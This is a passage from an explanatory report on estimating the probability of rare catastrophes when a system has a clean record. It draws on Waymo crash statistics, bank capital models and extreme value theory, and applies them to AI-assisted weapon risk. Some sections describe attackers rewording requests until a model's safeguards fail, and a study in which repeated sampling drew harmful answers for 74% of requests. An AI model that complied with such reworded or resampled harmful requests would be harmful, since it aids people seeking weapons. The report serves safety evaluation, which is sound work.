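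If the validator counts only fatal crashes that were Waymo's fault, and there were none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about the human rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. If the validator also counts the San Francisco and Arizona crashes, the upper limit rises to 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the validator can no longer conclude that the cars are at least as safe as people. The first comparison is biased in Waymo's favor because the human rate includes deaths that were someone else's fault. The second is biased against Waymo because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, while the national figure spreads a death in a two-car crash over the miles of both cars. Waymo also advises against using the national average, since crash rates differ so much from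 place to place.

After 271 million miles, the conclusion about deaths still depends on how two crashes are classified. The much better evidence on injuries may well mean fewer deaths too, but concluding that requires extrapolating from less serious events. Waymo could collect this evidence only because the public already lives with road injuries and will accept a new driver that causes fewer. The public does not accept any background rate of AI-assisted mass killing, so an AI developer has no such rate to improve on.

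### Where the formula fails for AI

The rule of three assumes that the record consists of $n$ independent draws with one fixed probability of failure, and that the same conditions will hold in the future. A language model in public use violates these assumptions in several ways, most of which make the record weaker evidence than it appears.

An update restarts the count, because standard statistical methods treat any change to a system or its use as invalidating the earlier evidence (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*). An assessor can carry some evidence over by arguing that the new version is probably no less safe, but this may not help much. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when its maker updates it. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version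 is no less safe needs another 19 million miles without a death. One who is 80% sure needs 170 million, which is more than the original version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor started with a strong belief that the original version met its design goal, but for the new version has only the comparison with the original.

The argument is strongest when the developer leaves the old system as it was and adds an independent safety monitor, so that the new system can only fail where the old one would have failed. The formula of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues implies that if there is a 1% chance the assessor's reasoning is wrong, even an endless clean record from the old system can't raise confidence in the new one above 99%. A new filter around an unchanged language model might meet this condition, but a newly trained model doesn't. It may also be more dangerous than an older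 model, which may have had a clean record only because it knew too little to help anyone build a weapon.

Queries are not independent either. This didn't matter for setting a limit per query, but it greatly weakens the evidence from a record without failures. If a single wording can get past a release's safeguards, the relevant sample size is the number of releases that have stayed clean after determined people searched for such a wording. With three clean releases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a release fails is 63%.

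Misuse isn't random, but the formula assumes it is. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict reliability only if the test inputs are a representative sample of later use, and that a program can be much less reliable for one user than for another. An attacker is an extreme example of a user for whom it is less reliable. If 1,000 attackers send 1,000 queries each, they account for about three queries in every million, so the overall record mostly reflects other people's use. Attackers also reword their requests until one works, so no single value of $p$ describes their queries.

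Finally, an unobserved harm looks the same as no harm. If monitoring catches only one harm in ten, zero observed harms support an upper limit of $30/n$ instead of $3/n$, and the 300 clean years become 3,000. Monitoring is incomplete even on the roads, where US regulators estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, according to Waymo. Companies that run driverless cars have to report crashes to the government, but Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warned that the current data are not good enough for monitoring a large expansion. And because a weapon may take several years to build, harms from an AI system's last few years of use may not have appeared in its record yet.

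### What billions of harmless uses support

Hundreds of millions of people have used AI systems for years, nearly always without harm. Experience with other technology suggests that such a record is some evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex software has turned out to be extremely reliable, and that the combined record of very many copies in use can demonstrate it. Their example is the Bell telephone system in the United States, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

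Suppose the model hasn't changed in a year, someone would have noticed the harm, and 365 billion queries went by without it. If the queries are close enough to independent, the validator can say with 95% confidence that the average probability of the harm is below about eight in a trillion per query, for the same model and for traffic like last year's. That is good evidence against any danger that ordinary use sets off, since a danger set off by one query in a billion would have caused about 365 catastrophes. The record is also strong evidence against the prediction that the release was almost certain to cause a catastrophe within the year.

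The validator has to judge a claim about the few people who are trying to cause harm, and the record for them is much shorter. On the assumed figures, it contains 1,000 attackers, and the validator may not know how many were competent or how many have given up. Another 365 billion queries about recipes and spreadsheets would add nothing to it.

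## How banks handled models with too few losses to test

Banks have also had to judge models with too few losses to test them. They lend to borrowers who almost never default, they face rare losses such as huge frauds, and they model recessions that never happen. Supervisors handled each case differently, but the bank always had capital to fall back on if the model was wrong.

### Loans that almost nobody defaults on

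A bank that lends to governments, other banks or a few large projects can go years without a default. Its observed default rate is then zero, which is a poor estimate of the risk, but the bank needs an estimate to calculate how much capital it must hold. Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004, required banks to add a margin of conservatism to such estimates, and a larger margin where the data were worse.

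Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed a way to calculate that margin. They use the upper confidence limit from the clean record as the estimate itself. If none of $n$ borrowers defaulted, the estimate at confidence level $\gamma$ is

$$\hat{p} = 1-(1-\gamma)^{1/n}.$$

For 100 borrowers and 90% confidence, this gives $1 - 0.1^{1/100} \approx 2.3\%$.

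A limit of 2.3% is high for a bank's best borrowers, so Pluto and Tasche also use the credit ratings. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C, and nobody has defaulted. They assume only that the ranking is right, so that A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C. In the worst case for A, all three grades are equally risky, so all 800 borrowers count as evidence about A. This method, which they call "most prudent estimation", reduces the limit for grade A from 2.3% to 0.29%.

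| Grade | Borrowers in the grade | Borrowers that count as evidence | Limit at 90%, independent defaults | Limit at 90%, correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.33% | 0.96% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.76% | 1.89% |

If riskier borrowers have not defaulted, that is evidence that safer borrowers are unlikely to default. But a clean record in grades A and B is not evidence that the riskier grade C is safe, because borrowers in A and B may have avoided default by being safer.

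The last column of the table drops the assumption that borrowers default independently. A recession hurts many of them at once, so Pluto and Tasche borrowed the model behind the Basel capital formula, in which the change in the value of borrower $i$'s assets is

$$V_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i.$$

Here $S$ is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and $\xi_i$ is borrower $i$'s own luck. A borrower defaults if $V_i$ falls below a fixed threshold. Pluto and Tasche set the correlation $\rho$ at 12%, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for companies.

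Correlation raises the limit because a year without defaults may just have been a good year for the economy. If the 300 borrowers in grade C had an average probability of default of 1.89% and defaulted independently, the chance of no defaults in a year would be about 0.3%. In the correlated model, a year one standard deviation better than average lowers the probability of default to about 0.5%, which raises the chance of no defaults to 23%. Averaged over good and bad years, the chance of no defaults is 10%, so 1.89% is the limit at 90% confidence.

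300 correlated borrowers provide as much evidence as about 120 independent ones. At 99.9% confidence, the equivalent number drops to about 67, so correlation reduces the evidence most when the validator wants to be very sure. Adding years of data helps much more than adding borrowers. With five years without defaults instead of one, the limit for grade C falls from 1.89% to 0.26%, if economic conditions in one year are only weakly related to those a few years later. Pluto and Tasche admitted that the value they chose for the strength of this relationship was partly a matter of taste.

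### What the prudent estimate is for

*Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) calls the method widely used. One reason may be that the UK's Financial Services Authority, then the bank supervisor, required an estimate of this kind, as noted in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011). But the authority let each firm choose the confidence level, which greatly affects the estimate. For 100 borrowers with no defaults, the estimated probability of default is 2.3% at 90% confidence and 0.7% at 50%.

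Pluto and Tasche argued for moderate confidence levels because the usual alternative, an average of past default rates, is about as likely to be too low as too high. Critics still found the results too conservative and the choice of level subjective. Tasche later suggested avoiding that choice by giving every possible default probability the same starting weight, updating the weights with the data, and taking the weighted average. For the 100 borrowers, this gives about 1%. The method still requires choosing starting weights, although Tasche found that a somewhat more pessimistic set gave similar results in practice.

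A validator still cannot tell from any of this whether the bank's own estimate is right. Suppose the bank's credit experts put the probability of default at 0.1%. The record of 100 borrowers is consistent with that estimate, but also with 2%. Pluto and Tasche likewise said that their method would add little to back-testing, because expert estimates would normally be well below the limit. The method is meant to give the bank a cautious number to use while nobody knows the true one.

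Supervisors accepted that back-testing might not work for portfolios with few losses. The Basel Committee's *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group related to validation* (2005) says that no single validation method suits every portfolio. Under the current guidance, in the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), having few defaults does not automatically bar a bank from using its own estimates. The guidance suggests ways to get more data, such as pooling records with other banks, combining rating grades or measuring defaults over several years. If borrowers have avoided default only because somebody supported them, the bank can use a fall to the lowest rating as a stand-in for default. If the estimate is still too unreliable, the bank can use the estimate's upper limit in the capital formula.

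The guidance also lists comparisons that don't require defaults by the bank's own borrowers. A bank can compare its ratings with those of a rating agency, with expert judgement, or with bond and share prices. These comparisons rely on outcomes from outside the bank, since rating agencies and investors have seen many other companies default.

Banks and supervisors have disagreed about how severe the data shortage is. When the Basel Committee proposed limits on credit models for low-default borrowers, industry lobbyists replied that there was enough data on many large companies and financial institutions, according to *Banks reject Basel's IRB data shortage claim* in the trade publication Risk.net.

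### Losses expected once in a thousand years

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and includes fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and fires. Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) allowed a bank to calculate its capital for this risk with its own model if its supervisor gave permission. The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year out of 1,000. Banks extrapolated this figure from a few years of their own loss records, plus other banks' losses and experts' scenarios, sometimes using extreme value models.

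A value-at-risk back-test produces 250 results a year to check a loss expected on one day in 100. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, banks estimated a loss expected once in 1,000 years and got only one result a year. If a bank's estimate was right, the chance of seeing no loss above it in five years was 99.5%. If such losses were really ten times as frequent, the chance was still 95.1%. To show with 95% confidence that their yearly probability was at most 0.1%, using only a record with no such losses, the bank would have needed about 3,000 years of data.

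Supervisors could have pooled results across banks. Over ten years, 100 banks would have one exceedance on average if their models were correct, and ten if every model understated the probability of an exceedance by a factor of ten. If losses were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 37% in the first case and 0.004% in the second. Pooling would therefore be a useful test of the industry as a whole, but it wouldn't identify which bank's model was wrong. Operational losses also aren't independent, since banks that sell the same product may face the same lawsuits.

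A single bank that lost more in one year than the capital it held for operational risk would have strong evidence against its model, but it would get that evidence only by suffering the loss the model was meant to prepare it for.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the AMA because the models were inherently complex and banks' methods differed too much for their results to be comparable (*Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*, 2016). These problems made banks' calculations of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) vary more and reduced confidence in capital ratios, which measure capital against those assets. The committee called supervisors' experience with the approach "mixed" (quoted by the consultancy Finadium, 2016). Its secretary general, Bill Coen, had already said that views about the AMA largely converged (Risk.net, *Basel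 Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*).

The committee did not give the lack of a back-test as a reason in that summary, but the lack probably made the other problems harder to solve. Banks' VaR estimates can also differ, but supervisors can check the exceedances after a year. If one bank's model gives a capital requirement of \$1 billion and a similar bank's model gives \$3 billion, and both estimate a loss expected once in 1,000 years, supervisors cannot realistically wait long enough to find out which is closer. A bank also saves money by choosing the model that gives the lower figure.

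The replacement is one formula for every bank. The European Banking Federation's *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative* (2016) describes the proposal as a single method that does not rely on models. The formula starts from a "business indicator", a measure of the bank's size taken from its accounts, and adjusts the result for the bank's own past losses. The committee adopted a revised version in December 2017.

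Supervisors stopped asking each bank for an estimate that they couldn't check, and set the amount of capital by a common formula instead. The formula's results are easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but nobody has shown that it predicts a once-in-1,000-years loss any better than the banks' models did.

### Recessions that never happen

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe scenario, such as unemployment doubling and house prices falling by a third. The model's forecast applies only if the scenario happens, and most scenarios never do. A validator can back-test the model by running it on last year's unemployment and house prices and comparing the predicted losses with the actual losses, but this mostly tests how the model behaves in ordinary years.

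Fitting past defaults isn't enough to validate a model, because models that fit equally well can make different predictions for worse conditions. Suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers defaulted when unemployment was 4%, and 3% when it was 6%. One model assumes that each extra point of unemployment adds half a percentage point to the default rate. Another assumes that every two extra points multiply the rate by 1.5. Both fit the record exactly, but at 10% unemployment the first predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, and the second predicts 6.75%, over a third more.

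The 2011 guidance accepts several substitutes for outcomes when a bank lacks the data for a back-test. One is benchmarking, or comparing the model with an alternative, as in the example. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to investigate any large difference, though a difference doesn't prove the model is wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. They also warned that a close match can give false comfort. If the bank in the example had built two additive models, their predictions would have matched at 10% unemployment, and both might have been wrong.

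Another check is sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes the inputs and observes how the output changes. If a small change in unemployment causes a surprisingly large change in predicted losses, the model may be unstable. The guidance also recommends changing several inputs together, because a model can give sensible results when unemployment or house prices change separately but strange ones when both change at once. Extreme inputs help show where the model stops giving sensible results. These tests can reveal a bad model, but a stable model, like both models in the example, can still be wrong.

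The bank can also adjust the answer in a cautious direction, for instance by using the 6.75%. The Federal Reserve and OCC supported this, with reservations. Choosing an extreme point on a distribution is not cautious if the distribution is wrong, and an assumption that is cautious today may not be in a few years. The regulators asked banks to define and measure how conservative an adjustment is, so that people who use the model can judge the claim. Too much caution may also lead users to ignore the model and developers to stop trying to improve it.

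Finally, the bank can limit what it uses the model for, rely partly on other models, or hold extra capital in case the model is wrong. The 2026 guidance keeps most of these options in a looser form. The Federal Reserve and OCC, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, now say the approach to outcomes analysis depends partly on what data are available. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

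### What capital does for a doubtful model

Capital allows a bank to use a model that nobody can fully test. Suppose a bank has lent \$1 million to each of 100 borrowers and holds \$8 million of capital against the loans. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, the bank can absorb eight defaults in a year. At the prudent estimate of 2.3%, and with independent defaults, it would see more than eight in about 0.05% of years. If the true probability of default is twice as high, this happens in about 4% of years. So even with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two, the bank's capital covers its losses in 96 years out of 100. (Correlated defaults would make both figures worse.)

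In 2008 some large banks lost more than their capital could cover, and governments rescued them with public money. But in most years capital absorbs the losses from a model's errors. Shareholders earn less or lose money, and the bank stays in business long enough to collect better data. When the Basel Committee first let banks model their own capital for credit risk in 2006, it couldn't calibrate the method on historical data, according to Risk.net's *Credit loss database reveals holes in Basel’s IRB formula*. Almost 20 years later, banks had compiled vast databases of losses.

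An AI developer could hold capital or buy insurance against harm from a weapon, and the expense might make the developer more careful. But the money could only compensate survivors and victims' families, whereas a bank's capital absorbs the loss on a bad loan so that depositors get all their money back.

The prudent estimate loses most of its use without that buffer. A bank can act on almost any number the method produces, because it can respond to a higher probability of default by holding more capital or charging a higher interest rate. For the weapon claim, one clean year supports an upper limit of 95%, and the developer has nothing to set aside against a 95% chance. If five developers with equal and independent risks pooled one clean year each, the limit would fall to 45%, still far above the 1% that the decision-maker in the example tolerates.

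Borrowing evidence from other systems doesn't help much either, because it only works from riskier systems to safer ones. Pluto and Tasche could use grade C's record for grade A because A was the safer grade. A new language model is usually more capable than earlier ones, which puts it in the position of the riskier grade, C.

The operational risk formula can't be applied directly to AI because it produces an amount of capital. But the reason for taking the estimate away from banks also applies to AI developers, who benefit from a low estimate of risk that no outcome will correct. A regulator could replace developers' estimates with a common rule, such as a ban on releasing models above a set level of ability without specified safeguards. The rule would need its own evidence, because setting that level too high would leave no buffer, whereas a bank still has some capital if the formula sets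 the amount somewhat too low.

Of the banks' approaches, the one for stress-test models applies best to AI, apart from the extra capital. A validator can compare rival estimates of the weapon risk, change their assumptions one at a time and together, and recommend limits on use that take effect before the harm happens. None of this requires a fund to pay for mistakes. If careful analysts' highest estimate of the yearly chance is one in ten, a cautious validator can use that figure and recommend that the developer restrict access or withhold the model.

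These checks would have to do more for AI than they do in a bank. Credit benchmarks draw on defaults that happened somewhere, while two estimates of the weapon risk may rely on the same guess about how many attackers there are. Rejection would also restrict an AI developer more than a bank. A bank whose credit model fails validation can usually go on lending and calculate its capital with a standard formula, but an AI developer has no such formula. If the evidence is too weak for a general release, the validator can approve only a narrower use or none.

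## Estimating unseen extremes with extreme value theory

A system that has never caused a catastrophe may still have caused many smaller harms, which the methods described so far don't use. Extreme value theory models the largest values in a sample, and people use it to estimate the probability of events larger than any on record. Some banks used it to model their rarest operational losses. If it worked for AI, a validator could use these smaller harms to learn something about the harm that must never occur.

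### Two theorems about large values

Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be the severities of $n$ events, drawn independently from the same distribution $F$. The chance that the largest, $M_n$, is no bigger than $x$ is $F(x)^n$. This formula is of little use if nobody knows $F$ at large values, because raising an estimate of $F(x)$ to the $n$th power magnifies any error in it.

The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem gets around this in the way the central limit theorem does for averages. Suppose there are constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$ for which the rescaled maximum $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ settles down to some limiting distribution as $n$ grows, and that this limit isn't just a single point. Then, apart from a shift and a change of units, the limit must be

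$$G_\xi(x) = \exp\left[-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right], \qquad 1+\xi x > 0,$$

which becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$ when $\xi = 0$. The number $\xi$ is the shape parameter. If it is positive, the probability of larger events falls slowly, like a power of their size. At zero it falls much faster, roughly exponentially, and if $\xi$ is negative there is a largest possible event. Most textbook distributions have such a limit, though some don't.

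An analyst who keeps only the largest event of each year throws away a lot of data, since one year may have had three severe storms. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem uses every event above a threshold $u$. If $F$ meets the condition for maxima, then as $u$ rises towards the largest possible value, the amount by which events exceed it approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X-u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

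The shape $\xi$ is the same as for the maxima. The scale $\sigma$ depends on the threshold and has the same units as the severity. When $\xi = 0$, the right-hand side is $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

If a fraction $\zeta$ of all events exceed the threshold, multiplying by $\zeta$ gives the probability that any one event exceeds $u + y$. Solving for the severity that an event exceeds with probability $p$ gives the return level:

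$$x_p = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right], \qquad \text{or} \quad x_p = u + \sigma \ln\frac{\zeta}{p} \quad \text{if } \xi = 0.$$

Insurers usually express a yearly probability as a return time, so a severity with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year has a return time of 100 years.

Both theorems are about limits, so they imply that the approximation improves as the threshold rises, but they don't establish how high the threshold must be for a particular $F$.

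### Setting the height of a dyke

Flood defence is the classic application of extreme value theory. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) mentions that the Netherlands applied the method to its highest sea levels to decide how high to build dams and dykes. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

The engineer first needs a measure of severity, such as the peak water level of each storm. Each storm should count only once because hourly readings from the same storm aren't independent. The engineer then chooses a threshold. If it is too low, the sample includes ordinary tides and the approximation is poor, and if it is too high, there are too few storms to fit anything. A common guide is to plot the average excess over each possible threshold and look for where the plot becomes a straight line. The fitted shape should also stop changing as the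 threshold rises. Suppose the engineer has 100 years of records and chooses 2 metres, which 200 storms exceeded.

The engineer then finds the values of $\xi$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed excesses most probable. Say these are $\xi = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.3$ metres. The engineer checks the fit by comparing the observed storms with the fitted distribution, paying most attention to the largest storms.

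Two storms a year exceed the threshold, so the level that the sea exceeds once in 100 years is the level that 1 in 200 of these storms exceeds, which is $2 + 0.3 \ln 200 \approx 3.6$ metres. The level that it exceeds once in 10,000 years is $2 + 0.3 \ln 20{,}000 \approx 5.0$ metres.

Finally, the engineer has to report how uncertain these levels are. In large samples, the standard error of the shape parameter is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of events above the threshold. Here it is 0.07, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.14. Refitting the scale at each end of that interval gives a range of roughly 3.3 to 4.0 metres for the 100-year level and 3.8 to 7.5 metres for the 10,000-year level. The second range is about five times as wide because the 10,000-year level is so far beyond the record.

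Even so, extreme value theory is useful for designing sea dykes. Every surge has a height in metres, and the same physics of wind and air pressure produces both moderate and severe surges. Conditions change as the sea rises, but engineers can measure the trend and adjust for it. Where a surge hits doesn't depend on where the dyke is weakest. If the range of estimated heights is too wide, engineers can build the dyke to the top of the range.

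Many successful uses of extreme value theory hardly extrapolate beyond the data. For example, *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* used 33 years of pneumonia and influenza deaths, from 1979 to 2011, to estimate that the highest death rate on record should be exceeded about once in the next 30 years.

### Why so much depends on the shape

Suppose 1% of events exceed the threshold, and a validator wants to know the size of the one-in-a-million event, so $\zeta/p$ in the return-level formula is 10,000. For three values of the shape parameter, the table gives that size and the probability of an event more than 27 scale units above the threshold.

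| Shape $\xi$ | Size of the one-in-a-million event (scale units above the threshold) | Probability of an event more than 27 scale units above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 in 100 trillion |
| 0.2 | 27 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1 in 21,000 |

An engineer cares most about the middle column, because the tolerated probability is fixed and the height of the dyke is unknown. Someone validating an AI system instead has to estimate the probability of a fixed harm, and that probability is 2.5 billion times as high in the bottom row as in the top row.

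A small sample isn't enough to tell these rows apart. With 5,000 events, 50 would exceed the threshold. If the true shape is 0.2, the estimate's standard error is 0.17, so a typical 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.53 and covers all three values. The shapes are hard to distinguish because the three distributions are nearly the same where most of the data are. The median excess is 0.69 scale units with shape 0, 0.74 with shape 0.2 and 0.83 with shape 0.5. The differences only become large near the top, where one excess in 50 is larger than 3.9 scale units with shape 0 and 12.1 with shape 0.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the few largest events, and adding or removing one can change it a lot.

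Distinguishing a shape parameter of 0.2 from zero takes about 140 events above the threshold, or 14,000 in total. Estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 220,000 in total. All of these must be harmful events whose severity has been measured.

### Wars and pandemics

Researchers have tried the method on catastrophes with long records. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 armed conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 victims. They set the threshold at 25,000 victims, which 331 conflicts exceeded, and estimated a shape parameter of 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12.

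When the shape is 1 or more, the distribution has an infinite mean, which can't be right for deaths because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by transforming the data before the fit. If $L$ is the smallest death toll they consider and $H$ is the world population, a toll of $y$ becomes

$$\varphi(y) = L - H \ln\frac{H-y}{H-L}.$$

This transformation hardly changes the observed tolls, but it moves the upper limit $H$ to infinity, so a distribution without an upper limit makes sense. Converting the fitted distribution back gives a finite mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 victims, with past tolls scaled up to today's population, that mean was 36.9 million, about twice the plain average of 17.7 million. The plain average is lower because it leaves out wars that are possible under the model but haven't happened.

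Their later study of pandemics applied the same approach to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. Only 25 exceeded their chosen threshold of 200,000 deaths. The estimated shape was 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. On the central estimates, an epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has about a 5% chance of killing 100 million. With the scale adjusted to match, that chance is roughly 0.2% at the low end of the interval and 11% at the high end.

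Because old death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb changed every toll at random by up to 20% and, separately, deleted up to seven epidemics at a time. The estimated shape parameter stayed above 1, which is good evidence that such errors don't explain the result. But they fitted the same type of distribution each time, so these checks can't show whether it was the right type.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, argued that the data can't settle whether the tail follows a power law. He fitted a log-normal distribution, whose shape parameter is zero in the limit, and it described the 72 epidemics about as well as a power law did. He then simulated sets of 72 epidemics from the log-normal. On average, a statistical test couldn't reject a power law for the largest 23 events in each set, even though none of them came from one. In the real data, the test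 couldn't reject a power law for the largest 21.

The choice between a log-normal and a power law greatly affects predictions. Corral asked how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 such epidemics on record killed an average of 21 million. The log-normal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and the power law gave an infinite one.

He also found that the estimated shape kept falling as he raised the threshold, from about 2.9 at 33,000 deaths to 2.2 at 360,000 and below 1 at the highest thresholds. This drift suggests that the threshold isn't yet high enough for the theorem to apply. Another of his objections is weaker. He pointed out that the Hill estimator, a common formula for the shape, can only give positive values, so a positive result doesn't show that the true shape is positive. But the figure of 1.62 came from fitting the generalised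 Pareto distribution, which can also have a zero or negative shape.

Corral argued that the record doesn't establish a power-law tail. He did not claim that the tail is thin, and he thought there were theoretical reasons to expect a power law. He also agreed that assuming one is more cautious.

### Whether the past still applies

Both theorems assume that all events come from one distribution, but researchers dispute this for wars. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) found that the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 were consistent with a process that never changed. If the process is unchanging, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. The relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from luck.

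Other studies did find changes. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found breaks around 1910 and 1950, among others, using a method that doesn't assume any particular distribution. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also found 1950 to be the most likely date. *Pi-Change* (2026) found two main breaks as well, but its method assumes in advance that breaks are likely at the world wars, so it adds little independent support.

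If the distribution did change around 1950, an analyst has to choose between a long record that is partly out of date and a recent one that is too short. Clauset counted only five large wars from 1940 to 2003, far too few to estimate the shape of the tail.

Epidemics have a similar problem. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. They accounted for this variation by letting the rate of epidemics change over time while keeping the distribution of their intensity fixed, which is reasonable if only the rate changes.

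### Whether small events resemble large ones

Extrapolation also requires the largest events to arise in much the same way as the smaller ones in the sample. In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson studied deadly quarrels of every size, from murders to world wars. As Fagan and colleagues recount, he found that their frequency fell with size to the power of about 2.4 up to 1,000 deaths, and about 1.5 beyond that. An analyst who had data only on the smaller quarrels and extended their pattern would conclude that one in 16,000 quarrels with more than 1,000 deaths goes on to exceed a million. The exponent of 1.5 gives one in 32.

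*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how the number of deaths changes from year to year within a conflict. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. An estimate of extreme death tolls based on civil wars would therefore be too low for wars between states.

Events can have different causes, as long as the mixture of causes stays the same and the sample above the threshold includes the causes of the worst events. Cirillo and Taleb, for example, say they don't assume a single process behind all wars. The danger is a cause that hasn't appeared yet. Suppose one harmful event in 10,000 comes from a separate mechanism that is always catastrophic, and the rest have a shape of zero. A sample of 5,000 events has a 61% chance of containing none of the catastrophic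 kind. In that case, the fit would look excellent, and the analyst would put the one-in-a-million event at a harmless 9 scale units above the threshold.

### What AI harm lacks

In the weapon example, the first problem is how to measure severity. A chatbot that gives a customer wrong information and a model that helps somebody build a weapon have no obvious unit in common, though money is one candidate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system of insurance for AI agents, compares an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company said false claims by Google's AI search had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. An insurer could measure both losses in dollars and might well learn something about next year's lawsuits. But these losses came from false statements that people believed, while help with a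 weapon does harm when the information is correct, so we could learn almost nothing about that harm from a thousand such lawsuits.

Conditions are also changing quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are rising, because people are using AI for more important things. A validator who pools several years of incidents therefore mixes different distributions, but restricting the data to the current model leaves very few incidents.

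Attackers also adapt to the safeguards, so the harms they cause aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. War is a partial counterexample, since enemies adapt to each other and Clauset still found a stable pattern over 180 years. But he had data on 95 wars to check for a pattern, and nobody has a comparable list of AI-assisted attacks.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) applies a simple insurance model to AI catastrophes, in which disasters arrive at random at a constant rate and each causes a random loss, but argues that analysts must first identify what the disasters could be. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts often disagree about both the scenarios and the numbers to assign to them. Extreme value theory can't help with the scenarios, because it only extrapolates from events that have already been measured. It is more likely to work for something testers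 can measure repeatedly, such as how likely individual queries are to produce harmful text.

### Whether the result is a bound

The top of an extreme value interval depends on an assumption about how severity is distributed, unlike the upper limit from the rule of three. The assumption is that the generalised Pareto distribution fits well at the chosen threshold and continues to fit out to the severity of the catastrophe. The interval's width reflects the uncertainty about $\xi$ and $\sigma$ under this assumption, but not the possibility that the assumption is false. The assumption can't be checked between the largest event on record and the catastrophe, because by definition there are no data in that range.

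The error can also go either way. If epidemics follow Corral's log-normal distribution, the power law overstates the risk of the very largest ones. Extrapolating from Richardson's small quarrels would have understated the risk of a great war by a factor of 500. The estimate therefore depends on the model, and even the upper end of its interval may be too low.

A validator could turn the estimate into a conditional bound by setting the highest shape parameter they consider possible. In the earlier table, if the shape parameter is at most 0.5 and the other figures are right, the probability of an event more than 27 scale units above the threshold is at most 1 in 21,000. Someone would then have to justify the limit of 0.5, because with a shape parameter of 1.5, about what Cirillo and Taleb found for wars, the probability would be 1 in 1,200.

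The method supports rejecting a release better than approving one. If even the lowest shape parameter that fits the data puts the probability of harm above the tolerated rate, the validator can object to the release without knowing the true shape. A low estimate doesn't justify approval in the same way, because the sample may be missing the mechanism that causes the harm.

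## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from small tests

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply once. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if the query has never produced a harmful answer.

Testing each query once can miss harmful answers that appear when the query is repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper from researchers at New York University and Columbia University, tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly varying answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

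Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, published in February 2025, uses elicitation probabilities to predict what happens when a model receives far more queries than anyone has tested. Anthropic's researchers tried the method on several of the company's own Claude models.

### From the largest probabilities to a forecast

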